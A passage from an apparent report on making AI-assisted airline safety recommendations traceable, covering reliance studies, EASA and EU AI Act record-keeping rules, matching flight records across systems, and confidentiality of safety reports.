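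Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the tool had considered, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. If safety managers are similar, they will learn more from a clear statement of which records the assistant did and did not search than from an explanation of how the model works.

#### Explanations and source links outside aviation

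The remaining experiments tested members of the public or general readers on everyday questions and short articles. They isolate the effect of explanations and sources better than the pilot study does, but their results may not apply to safety analysts.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful of these studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They preregistered it and gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional LLM. The researchers varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what an operator would want. Either addition also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up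 question.

The explanations in this study gave details supporting each answer and did not necessarily reflect how the AI reached it. They helped people catch errors only when an explanation contradicted itself. This happened in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people relied on those answers less.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a task more like an analyst's. An AI system had extracted facts from three articles about conservation, such as a study's location or main finding, and the researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong. Participants judged each fact with one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the fact, or an LLM's explanation. Those with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but they missed more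 of the errors. The researchers had instructed the LLM to justify the answer, as most assistants do by default, so the result may not apply to explanations that criticise an answer.

Both studies favour sources over explanations, but many people never open the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often people used the references in several chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users did so most, and even they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. User satisfaction stayed high, even for systems with less accurate references.

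Checking can also be superficial. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but they still accepted wrong answers. Some asked the same chatbot whether its answer was right, and others stopped after finding one source that agreed. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes similar earlier research in which sources made people more confident. In that research, people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, but they still relied on it too much.

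These results are consistent with each other if sources mostly help the minority of people who read them. For everyone else, a row of links may only make an answer look well supported. A safety analyst might do better than the participants because checking is her job and her name goes on the recommendation, or she might do worse after approving 200 sound drafts in a row. Nobody seems to have measured this in an airline's safety department.

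In the meantime, an airline could make checking easier. In the runway example, the assistant could show the relevant sentence from each crew report beside claim 1, the count of late runway changes, instead of linking to 14 separate files. This would probably work less well for claim 4, that the crews' main difficulty was reprogramming the flight management system, because a reader needs the whole report to judge which difficulty was the main one. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may need the full source when an answer is complex.

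### Could good results replace a trace?

People in aviation already act on judgements that nobody can trace. ECA and IFALPA praise the intuition of experienced pilots, which leaves no more of a record than a neural network does. Engineers also judge some systems by their test results, as with the helicopter weight estimator. An operator could reasonably ask why a tool that drafts recommendations should face a stricter standard if its advice has been good for three years.

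One professional who responded to EASA's survey wanted regulators to treat AI like humans, because neither behaves deterministically. Another would accept automated inspection after a transition period in which people checked the machine's work and found it at least as accurate as a mechanic's. The Flight Safety Foundation paper similarly recommends running the AI alongside existing methods, comparing the two, and expanding the AI's use only once it has demonstrated safe performance.

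LLMs can answer questions, and people also invent reasons after the fact. The common reply that an expert can answer questions and a model cannot is therefore only partly convincing.

A record without harm doesn't rule out rare harmful recommendations. Suppose an assistant has made 600 recommendations and none has caused harm. If 1 in 200 of its recommendations were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 600 would still be about 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the record can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate of almost 1 in 200. That could be far too high for flight safety advice, and a small airline might take years to accumulate 600 recommendations.

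Even for fairly common events, it takes a long time to measure whether a recommendation worked. The airline in the example had 62 unstable approaches at the airport in six months. Suppose the briefing really reduces them by a fifth, to about 50. Counts of this size vary by seven or eight from chance alone, so a drop of 12 could easily be luck. If traffic stayed the same, the airline would need about 17 months of data before the briefing and another 17 after it to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. For runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, the airline might count zero in both periods and be unable to tell whether the briefing helped.

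An analyst can see from a trace in a few minutes, without an accident or a three-year wait, that claim 3 lacks any stable approaches for comparison. The trace doesn't show whether the briefing would work. Tracing tests the grounds for a recommendation, which is the best anyone can do when the outcomes are too few to count. This will often be the case, because one of the main attractions of AI in the Flight Safety Foundation paper is that it may find signals too scattered or infrequent for people to notice.

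For frequent outputs that people can check quickly, the objection seems right. EASA could take 400 of the 18,000 reports it receives in a year, have experts label them, and estimate a classifier's accuracy to within two or three percentage points. It would learn less from any study of the classifier's weights. Knowing the average accuracy would still not prevent a mistake on the one unusual report that worries Powel, but neither would a trace, unless someone had a reason to open that report. The objection applies only partly to failure predictors. When engineers remove a part that the system flagged, they soon find out whether the warning was right, but they learn much less about the parts that the system failed to flag.

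Two of the arguments for traceability apply even when a tool gets good results. A tool with a perfect record may still have used flight data in ways the pilots never agreed to. And if a recommendation does go wrong, an investigator can't learn from the tool's past accuracy what information the head of flight operations had when she accepted it.

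## What aviation and AI rules require to be recorded

An investigator who wants to know what information the head of flight operations had would start with the records airlines must keep by law. In the EU, the air operations regulation (Regulation 965/2012) requires operators to have a record-keeping system that makes their activities reliably traceable, including their work on hazards and risks. In the United States, the safety management system (SMS) rule requires operators to keep the results of a risk assessment for as long as the related risk control remains relevant, and the results of safety monitoring for at least five years.

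Neither requirement was written for AI. An airline could probably meet both with a form that names the hazard, the risk rating, the briefing and the manager who accepted it. That form would cover the decision link fairly well, but the requirements don't make clear whether the airline must also keep the assistant's inputs, its version or the documents it cited. Rules written for AI are much more specific about these records, but most are still drafts, and they mainly concern products that need approval.

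### EASA's concept paper

The most detailed list is in EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, from March 2024. It sets objectives for an "applicant", meaning whoever asks for approval of a system that contains a machine-learning model. EASA calls the paper, which isn't law, a first set of usable objectives and offers it as preparation for later rules.

An applicant's obligations depend partly on the system's AI level. At Level 1A, the system helps a person take in or analyse information, and at Level 1B, it helps the person choose a decision or action. At Level 2A, the system carries out some tasks itself under a fixed division of work, and at Level 2B, the person and the system can change that division as they work. The runway assistant resembles Level 1B because it suggests an action and a manager decides. EASA also classifies as Level 1B a proposed tool that marks possible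 damage in thermal images of an aircraft, because the inspector still signs off.

| Subject | What the applicant should do | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality (DA-04) | Set requirements for the data, including knowing its origin and tracing it through every processing step | 1A and above |
| Data management (DM-01 to DM-08) | Identify sources, document cleaning and transformation, separate training data from test data, verify the result | 1A and above |
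| Configuration (CM-01) | Control versions and changes, log problems, archive the material and set a retention period | 1A and above |
| Explanations for developers and investigators, and monitoring (EXP-01 to EXP-08) | Establish who needs explanations, choose methods, give a confidence level, monitor inputs and outputs | 1A and above |
| Recording of operation (EXP-09) | Record what is needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | 1A and above |
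| Explanations for users (EXP-10 to EXP-16) | Give clear, relevant explanations at the right time, with more detail on request | 1B and above |

The other factor is criticality, or how much harm a failure could do. EASA expects stricter work on more critical systems and, for now, will not accept machine learning in the most critical ones.

Under the data objectives, the airline would have to trace each report used to train its text classifier from the pilot's original text to the labelled copy, and document steps such as correcting spelling or standardising reports written in different languages. It would also have to keep the test data independent of the training data, which is easy to get wrong with crew reports. If the captain and first officer both report the same runway change, and one report goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the classifier will look better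 than it is.

The items to be controlled under the configuration objective include the model, the data sets and the software that transformed the data. EASA asks applicants to manage reproducibility and a retention period, but doesn't specify how many years the period should last.

When data comes from outside, the applicant may treat a later stage as the origin, provided it explains how the source was managed up to that point. The objectives are looser still for a ready-made model. The buyer needs a test data set that meets the data objectives, but can rely on the vendor's documentation for much of the training process. An airline that bought its classifier could therefore meet the data objectives without seeing the reports used to train it.

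EXP-09, on recording, comes closest to what an investigator would want. EASA distinguishes three uses of the recordings: the operator's own safety monitoring, the applicant's continuing assessment of the product, and official accident investigation. For all three, the recordings should let someone reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. For safety monitoring, they should also show the nature and time of each departure from expected behaviour, and support trend analysis. For investigations, they should show how the user and the system interacted, which may mean recording the user's voice or screen.

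The recording can happen outside the AI system, and the people entitled to use the data need tools that make it readable. For the runway assistant, this would mean keeping at least the analyst's question, the documents fetched, the draft and her changes, within the limits confidentiality law places on crew reports.

From Level 1B, EASA also expects users to receive explanations that help them judge whether an output is appropriate. Suggested contents include the sources used, the contextual information the system selected, and the weight it gave to each factor. An assistant can list its sources from a log, but it is much less certain that an LLM can report the weight it gave to each factor.

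A separate provision, ORG-06, would have organisations make safety-related AI systems auditable by internal and external parties, including the authorities.

The paper doesn't settle what the airline in the example must do, for two reasons. First, it covers models that are frozen before approval and trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and leaves LLMs for later. Second, it has no worked guidance for the three safety-management uses closest to a safety department's work: quality control of Europe's central report repository, automatic capture of data from safety reports, and automatic risk classification. Each has a heading, under which EASA promises to develop the use case in a future revision.

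### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules under task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the work. EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its consultation page describes the draft as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act and could later extend to other parts of aviation. According to the full title given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the package also includes acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The biggest change from Issue 02 is therefore in legal form, from a discussion of what EASA might expect to draft rules that operators could eventually have to follow.

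The draft also seems to require record-keeping. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA says organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and "maintain traceable records" for oversight and investigations. The data requirements include traceability, quality controls and independence between data sets. EASA also rules out models that keep learning while in use. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. That would make it easier to establish which version produced a recommendation, since the version could change only at recorded times.

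The first NPA does not connect these specifications to the rules for airlines, maintenance or air traffic services. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that a second NPA would make the connection in 2026. The specifications had not become binding by September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its recent work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Its paper still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and listed no second NPA.

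EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's September paper still called the document a proposed issue. The new issue matters less to an airline safety department than to a drone operator, because the airline isn't trying to take the manager who accepts the recommendation out of the process. The agenda for EASA's AI conference that September included LLMs as an emerging technology, so how EASA would treat them did not look settled.

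### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets general duties for AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles bear directly on traceability:

- Article 10 concerns data governance. Developers must manage their training, validation and test data properly, which includes attention to how they collected it, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what biases or gaps it has.
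- Article 12 concerns logging. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it performs.
- Article 14 concerns human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

Article 12 is vague about what to log, except for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. Their logs must cover the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list would suit safety recommendations, but the Act does not extend it to other systems. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard that has reached the public enquiry stage, also lists separate record-keeping clauses for biometric systems.

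For aviation products, Articles 10, 12 and 14 do not apply directly. The relevant provisions, as adopted in 2024, work as follows:

1. Annex I, Section B lists product laws that keep their own approval systems. It includes the law on civil aviation security and the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation, but the latter only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment.
2. Under Article 2(2), high-risk systems related to those products are subject directly only to Article 6(1), which classifies them, Articles 102 to 109, which amend other laws, and Article 112, on reviews of the Act. Article 57, on supervised testing schemes, applies only once the aviation rules incorporate the high-risk requirements.
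3. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, it must take into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 8 to 15.

An aircraft manufacturer therefore has a duty to log under Article 12 only if the Commission writes one into aviation rules, with EASA preparing the text. Under Article 108, the Commission must "take into account" the requirements, which leaves it room to adapt them. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is in Section 3, so Article 108 does not carry it over.

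Article 108, as worded in 2024, covers airworthiness, air traffic management and air navigation services, and unmanned aircraft. It does not cover air operations, which includes airline safety departments. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have extended the same instruction to further fields, including air operations, so the current consolidated text may list more fields. EASA plans to cover fields outside the 2024 list in any case. Its terms of reference have a separate subtask for them, and the regulations it intends to amend include those on air operations, aerodromes and ground handling.

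A safety tool could still come directly under the high-risk duties through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including monitoring and evaluating the performance or behaviour of workers. An assistant that looks for patterns at an airport does not do this. But if the airline used the same flight data to rank individual pilots by how often their approaches were unstable, the tool could well count as high-risk, and Articles 10, 12 and 14 would then apply without any EASA rule.

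The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 10, 12 and 14 would not automatically apply to an aircraft system on either date, because those requirements still have to come through aviation rules.

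Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, match EASA's ethics objectives with Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act. Some objectives stay as they are, while others move, such as over-reliance, which goes from ethics to human factors. An operator that built its records around the numbering in Issue 02 will probably have to relabel some of them.

### The United States and the joint standard

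The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and does not require anyone to keep records. It distinguishes AI that stops learning before use from AI that continues to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. It also separates work on making AI safe from work on using AI to improve safety. The runway assistant belongs mostly to the second kind. The later FAA work discussed above, the SMART planning tool and the survey by Gilbert and colleagues, is software and research rather than regulation.

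For an American airline, the SMS rule therefore matters more than the roadmap. An airline could reasonably treat the assistant as a new system under that rule, because the assistant affects which hazards the airline notices. It would then assess the risk that the assistant misses reports and keep the assessment on file. The rule does not clearly require this for an office tool.

EUROCAE and SAE have also been developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation products, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. In March 2024, EASA described it as under work and expected to refine its own means of compliance as the standard progressed. Waller's slides, from the time of the NPA consultation, show the joint working group but no published standard, and EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not mention it. These sources do not confirm that a final edition exists, so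 an operator should check with EUROCAE and SAE before citing one. The standard is for products that need approval, and would serve roughly the same purpose for them as DO-178C does for conventional aircraft software. It would not normally cover a safety department's search assistant.

### When an in-house tool needs no approval

All these documents become useful to an auditor once someone has to seek approval. An airline that builds or buys an assistant for its own safety office may never need approval, because the software doesn't fly aircraft, control traffic or sign off repairs, and a person can reject its drafts.

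In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA briefly addressed such tools and said that aviation rules should include a risk-based filter for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that people can rely on it for a given purpose, if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Engineers working on conventional software similarly qualify a tool if it replaces a check and nobody verifies its output. But the paper is a contribution to an international discussion, so airlines cannot cite it as a legal exemption.

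The test sounds easy to pass, since an analyst reviews every draft. It is much harder to pass claim by claim. Suppose crews filed 180 reports about the airport between January and June, of which the classifier labelled 14 as runway changes. (The 180 is invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Output | A check that does not depend on the assistant | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: 14 reports of late runway changes | Read all 180 reports | Yes, in nine hours at three minutes each |
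| Claim 2: 62 unstable approaches | Query the FDM log directly | Yes, in minutes |
| Claim 3: more unstable approaches after a late change | Combine air traffic data with a count of all approaches | Only with data the assistant did not cite |
| Claim 4: reprogramming was the main difficulty | Have a second analyst read the reports without seeing the draft | Yes, but the two may disagree |
| Claim 5: the manual requires a new briefing | Read the current manual | Yes, in minutes |
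| The choice of this hazard over others | Repeat the whole analysis without the assistant | Yes, but then the assistant saves no time |

For claim 1, most analysts would open the 14 cited reports and confirm that each describes a late runway change. This check finds reports that don't belong, but not reports that the classifier missed. If the classifier finds 80% of such reports and all 14 are correct, the total is 17 or 18, and the three or four it missed are not among the citations.

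She could instead read a random sample of 60 of the 166 unlabelled reports, which would take three hours. If none described a late runway change, she could be 95% confident that no more than six such reports had been missed. This seems proportionate for a crew briefing, because six more reports would only strengthen the case. But it isn't full verification, and EASA's wording makes no allowance for sampling.

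The last row is the hardest to verify. The analyst asked what stood out at the airport, so the answer also implies that nothing more important did. If the assistant overlooked four reports of a confusing taxiway, checking its five claims would not reveal them. Full verification is practical for a closed question, such as how many events the log contains, but for an open question it requires someone to analyze the reports by hand, which the airline bought the tool to avoid.

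It's also unclear what "independently" means. EASA's concept paper defines independence, for assurance purposes, as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. By that definition, a colleague would be a better verifier than the analyst who wrote the question and wants to send the draft on. The conference paper doesn't say whether the same definition applies to tools, or whether another AI system could do the checking. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post about the NPA, lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the systems that the draft excludes. If this is accurate, a second LLM could not acceptably replace a person. However, the post is a weak source for the wording of a legal draft, and exclusion would mean that such a tool has no route to approval under the draft, not that an airline may use it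 freely.

Taken literally, the test is met only for the claims that staff have checked without the runway assistant's help, not for the recommendation as a whole. The airline should therefore qualify the assistant to a level that matches the risk. That level would presumably be low. An unnecessary briefing wastes some of the pilots' attention, though a hazard that never reaches a draft is a more serious danger. But the airline has no settled procedure for qualifying the assistant. In Issue 02, EASA discussed existing tool-qualification standards only for models that stand in for engineering simulations, and left the details to a later issue. Waller's slides show AI-based tools as a separate line of work in a phase from 2024 to 2027.

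Until there is a procedure, the airline can rely less on the tool by treating the assistant's answer as a lead. Staff could establish claims 1, 2 and 5 from the original records, and drop claim 3 unless someone obtains the air traffic data. The airline would have to continue its ordinary hazard review, so that someone might still see a report the assistant missed. It would also need evidence of what staff checked, because a signature on the draft doesn't show whether the analyst read 14 reports or 180.

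## Following data through reports, flight recordings and maintenance records

To confirm that one of the 14 crew reports describes a real late runway change, the analyst has to find the same flight in at least one other system. This is harder than opening a cited document because each system identifies flights differently and uses its own clock. A wrong match is also hard to notice, because the trace still looks complete even though it leads to a different flight.

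### One flight in four systems

Suppose the report concerns flight 482, which landed just after midnight. The controller changed the runway eight minutes before landing. The crew fell behind and extended the flaps slightly above the maximum speed for doing so. This invented flight left four records:

| Record | How it names the flight | Time it gives | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew report | Flight number 482 | 14 March, "around midnight" | Late runway change, too fast, flap warning |
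| Air traffic data | A call sign that doesn't contain 482 | Landing at 23:18:22 UTC, 14 March | New runway assigned at 23:10 |
| FDM segment | Recording number and aircraft registration | Landing at 23:18:40 UTC, 14 March | High speed at 1,000 feet, flap limit exceeded by 6 knots |
| Maintenance entry | Registration and logbook page | 05:40 local time, 15 March | Flap inspection, no damage found |

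The analyst starts with the crew report and the air traffic data. Airlines often use call signs that differ from the flight number, so she needs the airline's schedule to match the two. The crew wrote 14 March because they departed that evening, but the schedule lists the landing under 15 March because local time is an hour ahead of UTC. If she searches the schedule for flight 482 landing on 14 March, she finds the previous night's flight, which has the same number, route and aircraft type, so the error is easy to miss.

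To get from the air traffic data to the flight recording, she needs to know which aircraft flew. If the airline swapped aircraft an hour before departure and nobody updated the schedule, she will open the wrong aircraft's recording. Even if she opens the right one, its clock and the air traffic clock differ by 18 seconds. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time and descends about 220 feet on a normal approach, enough to change whether it appears stable at 1,000 feet. The speeds will also differ, because radar measures speed over the ground and the flap limit applies to airspeed. With a 20-knot headwind, the two differ by 20 knots even though both are correct.

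The maintenance entry records the aircraft and the fault but not the flight. It can still be matched to the flight because the engineers inspected the flaps before the next departure. If the crew had not reported the problem and FDM had revealed it three days later, the aircraft would have made a dozen other flights before the inspection. If the engineers had replaced a part, the removed part's later history would be recorded under its serial number, perhaps on a different aircraft.

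Each system also has its own event codes. The safety department might file the report under air traffic control, while FDM logs a speed event and maintenance logs work on the flight controls. The airline then translates the report's code into ADREP, the international taxonomy for occurrences, in a format compatible with ECCAIRS, the European reporting software. According to EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, compatible reports go straight into the authority's ECCAIRS environment, and the authority has 30 days after registering a notification to send it to the European repository. If five of the airline's codes map to a single ADREP code, nobody can tell from the repository's copy which one the airline used.

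The airline can manage most of these problems by keeping the original value next to the converted one, along with the conversion rule. The PROV graph should also include the join as a step and list the fields it compared, so that someone who suspects a wrong match can repeat the join.

### Deciding whether two entries describe the same flight

Entity resolution means deciding whether two entries refer to the same thing, such as a flight, an aircraft or an event. It can fail in two ways. A false match joins entries about different things, as when the analyst finds the previous night's flight 482 instead of the right one. A missed match leaves entries about the same thing separate, so an event reported by both the captain and the first officer counts as two.

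A common method of matching records compares their fields and weights each agreement. Suppose a crew report gives the airport and the date but no flight number, and the airline made 20 landings there that day. The odds that a particular landing is the right one start at 1 to 19. Each further field that agrees multiplies those odds by how often the field agrees for true matches divided by how often it agrees for unrelated flights.

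- The aircraft type agrees for 98% of true matches and 40% of unrelated flights, a ratio of 2.45.
- The landing runway agrees for 95% of true matches and 50% of unrelated flights, a ratio of 1.9.
- A flap-speed event appears in 90% of true matches and 1% of unrelated flights, a ratio of 90.

The first two agreements bring the odds to about 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Because the flap event is rare, adding it raises the odds to about 22 to 1, or 96%. The calculation assumes that the agreements are independent, which is doubtful if, for example, one aircraft type always uses the longer runway.

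The airline then chooses a threshold for accepting a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, and the better choice depends on what the match is for. An engineer looking for a damaged flap can check several candidate flights. Missed matches matter more when someone is counting events, because each one may cause the same event to be counted twice.

Errors in matching records can also change the answer to a question. Claim 3 in the runway recommendation was that approaches with a late runway change were unstable more often. Suppose the analyst obtains the missing air traffic data and learns that the airline flew 2,000 approaches there in six months.

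| Quality of the joins | Unstable after a late change | Unstable without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20 of 200 (10%) | 42 of 1,800 (2.3%) | 4.3 |
| One fifth of late changes joined to the wrong flight at random | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 45 of 1,800 (2.5%) | 3.4 |
| Half of late changes missed, but only on stable flights | 20 of 110 (18%) | 42 of 1,890 (2.2%) | 8.2 |

Random false matches make a real difference look smaller. The case in the last row is more worrying because careful staff could cause it. If they look up the air traffic record by hand for every unstable approach but use an automatic join that misses half the changes for all other flights, the effect appears almost twice as large as it is. The airline should therefore match all flights by the same method, even if it could match the unstable approaches more accurately. Flight Safety Foundation warns that fragmented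 data can create false confidence in AI-supported analysis, and uneven matching is one way this could happen.

### Merged reports, summaries and codes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) explains unusually clearly what happens to a report's text. NASA has run this voluntary scheme since 1976 as a neutral party between the people who report and the FAA. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), published in NASA's CALLBACK newsletter, gives the total as over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 now arriving in a typical month.

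NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) processes reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff combine reports about the same event into one record, so there are fewer records than reports. If a report merits fuller analysis, an analyst codes it and may telephone the person who submitted it and add their answers. NASA removes the identifying data and destroys the original report, both on paper and electronically.

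Even the original report that ASRS receives is often a partial copy. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the burden of reporting, estimates that 107,100 of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, or 85%, come through airlines, which forward selected fields from their own forms. The airline may still have the fuller report, but readers can't trace it from the public record.

Each record in the database has a narrative and a synopsis of one or two sentences by an analyst, which most people who search the database see first. NASA's *Search Strategies* recommends the synopsis for screening large numbers of records. A record in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) shows what a synopsis can leave out. The analyst's synopsis accurately states that a hobby drone pilot flew over a restricted area by mistake, that the pilot's usual airspace app had been retired, and that the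 pilot did not use any of the other available apps. In the narrative, the pilot also describes following the app's link to the FAA's website and getting an error, then checking an aeronautical chart that did not mark the area. An LLM that received only the synopsis would probably recommend reminding pilots about the replacement apps. The narrative also supports repairing the link and reviewing the chart.

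Free text also makes it hard to find the same set of reports twice. The ASRS search matches the exact text typed, so NASA advises users searching for takeoffs to include "tkof", "take off" and "take-off". Until August 2009, the reports used many FAA abbreviations, such as FLC for flight crew. The search tool converts many of them, but a trend that spans 2009 could still reflect a change in vocabulary.

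NASA suggests that users save their search terms and sometimes the list of record numbers. The record numbers matter more for a trace, because the same search a year later may return additional reports. An airline should also keep the exported file. On its *ASRS Database Online* page, NASA asked people who process its exports with scripts to explain by June 2026 how changes to the database's structure would affect them. A script that reads the ninth column may keep running after a change but take its data from the wrong field.

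People inside an airline also correct reports. If the first officer of flight 482 later writes that the runway change came ten minutes before landing, not five, and the system overwrites the old text, July's recommendation will cite a sentence that no longer exists. The airline needs to keep both versions and record which one the assistant read. When it has to delete a report, it can keep a stub with the report's key, the date of deletion and the recommendations that used it, so that people can see why the count of 14 became 13.

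Codes are easier to count than text, but two people may code the same report differently. NASA checks the coding before a report enters the database, but its briefing gives no rate of agreement between analysts. An airline can measure its own. Suppose two analysts each decide whether 100 reports involve a runway change. Both label the same 10 as runway changes and the same 80 as not, and each labels five more that the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of all the reports, but on only half of the 20 that at least one of them labelled as runway changes. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement, is 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a recommendation that depends on 14 reports with one label, the 50% figure is the most informative of the three. Without it, the safety department can't tell whether a rise from 14 to 17 reports reflects a change in the operation or a change of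 analyst.

### How far confidentiality rules let a trace go

When NASA invited comments on its reporting schemes in 2025, one person recommended LLMs for summarising reports. Another warned that automated processing would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee "anonymous reporting without traceability". Auditors reasonably want to trace data back to its source, while reporters reasonably want to stay anonymous, and each scheme settles this conflict differently.

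NASA's analysts permanently de-identify ASRS reports by removing names, employers and exact times, and the accession number on each record "cannot be traced back to the respondent". NASA returns the part of the form with the name and time stamp to the reporter, who may need it as proof of filing. The FAA will not impose a penalty for an inadvertent violation if, among other conditions, the person can prove that they filed a report within ten days. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations, quotes 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement except for information about accidents or crimes. An older version of the FAA's policy, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, adds that NASA refers reports about accidents or crimes to the authorities without removing names.

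An auditor can therefore trace an ASRS record forward to every study that used it, but can trace it back no further than an account that NASA has not verified and others can check only to a limited extent. NASA also warns that the number of reports about a problem can't establish how common it is and gives, at best, a minimum number of occurrences.

Part 193 of the same federal code restricts the FAA from disclosing safety information that people or companies give it voluntarily and that it has formally designated as protected. The FAA can still release such information in some cases, for example to correct an unsafe condition. Part 193 does not stop an airline from linking its own reports to its own flights, so the airline can trace a recommendation to data that the FAA would not release to an outsider.

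The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) restricts the names in occurrence reports to a small group inside each organisation. An airline designates people to handle the reports, and other staff may see personal details only when an investigation makes it absolutely necessary. National databases must not contain personal details, so an authority working from its own database can't trace a recommendation back to a crew, though an airline can through its designated staff. The regulation also limits the use of reports to maintaining or improving safety and forbids using them to assign blame. The UK has kept a version of these rules, including a duty in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, Article 15* (2014) for organisations to keep the details of occurrences appropriately confidential.

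The European Union (2014) also defines two degrees of removal. Disidentified information no longer contains personal data such as names and addresses. Anonymisation also removes details that could let someone infer who the reporter was. A report that mentions flight 482 on 14 March arguably meets the first definition, although anyone with the crew roster could identify both pilots.

EU air operations rules require flight data monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. EASA's standard way of complying includes a written procedure, agreed with crew representatives, that lets only specified people see the data. When engineers need the data for maintenance, the procedure should prevent them from learning who flew. So the airline may link flight 482's recording to the flap inspection as long as the result leaves out the crew's names. If an analyst needs to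 ask the crew what happened, an intermediary whom both sides accept can ask for them. In the United States, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The conditions that ECA and IFALPA describe would block some links between records at an earlier step. If data may not leave the FDM programme without further consent, copying a recording into an AI assistant's document store might breach the agreement, even if nobody looks up the crew.

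### Finding one flight among 620

Public ASRS records typically give only the month and a six-hour block instead of the exact date and time. Many also replace the airport with "ZZZ", which AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, describes as a generic code that protects anonymity. But it is hard to fix a hazard at one airport without naming the airport.

Suppose a report names an airport with 620 landings that month. If landings are spread evenly over the day, narrowing the time to a six-hour block leaves a quarter of them, or 155. That is too many candidates for an auditor who wants to compare the report with a flight recording, so she looks for further details. The shares below are invented.

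| Detail in the report | Share of flights that fit | Flights left |
|---|---|---|
| Month | All | 620 |
| Six-hour block | 1 in 4 | 155 |
| Aircraft type | 1 in 5 | 31 |
| Late change of runway | 1 in 10 | About 3 |

With three flights left, she can read all three recordings and look for the flap event. But the same details could help someone identify the reporter. The three flights had six pilots, and if the reporter mentions being the first officer, only three remain. ASRS records also often include the reporter's total flying hours. If the record lists about 9,400 hours, a manager who knows that only one of the three has that many can identify the reporter.

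The figure of 155 also overstates the anonymity of some reporters, because few airports are equally busy at all hours. If only 12 of the 620 landings took place between midnight and 6 a.m., the aircraft type and the runway change would probably leave just the reporter's own flight. The details can also overlap. If every flight with that aircraft type arrives in the same hour, the type adds little information once the block is known.

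How well the report protects the reporter depends on who reads it. A member of the public may be able to get a list of landings from a flight-tracking website, but has no crew roster. The reporter's employer has both, and is probably the reader the reporter has most reason to fear. Removing another detail, such as the runway change, would protect the reporter better, but the report would then no longer describe the hazard.

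### Keys, gatekeepers and restricted originals

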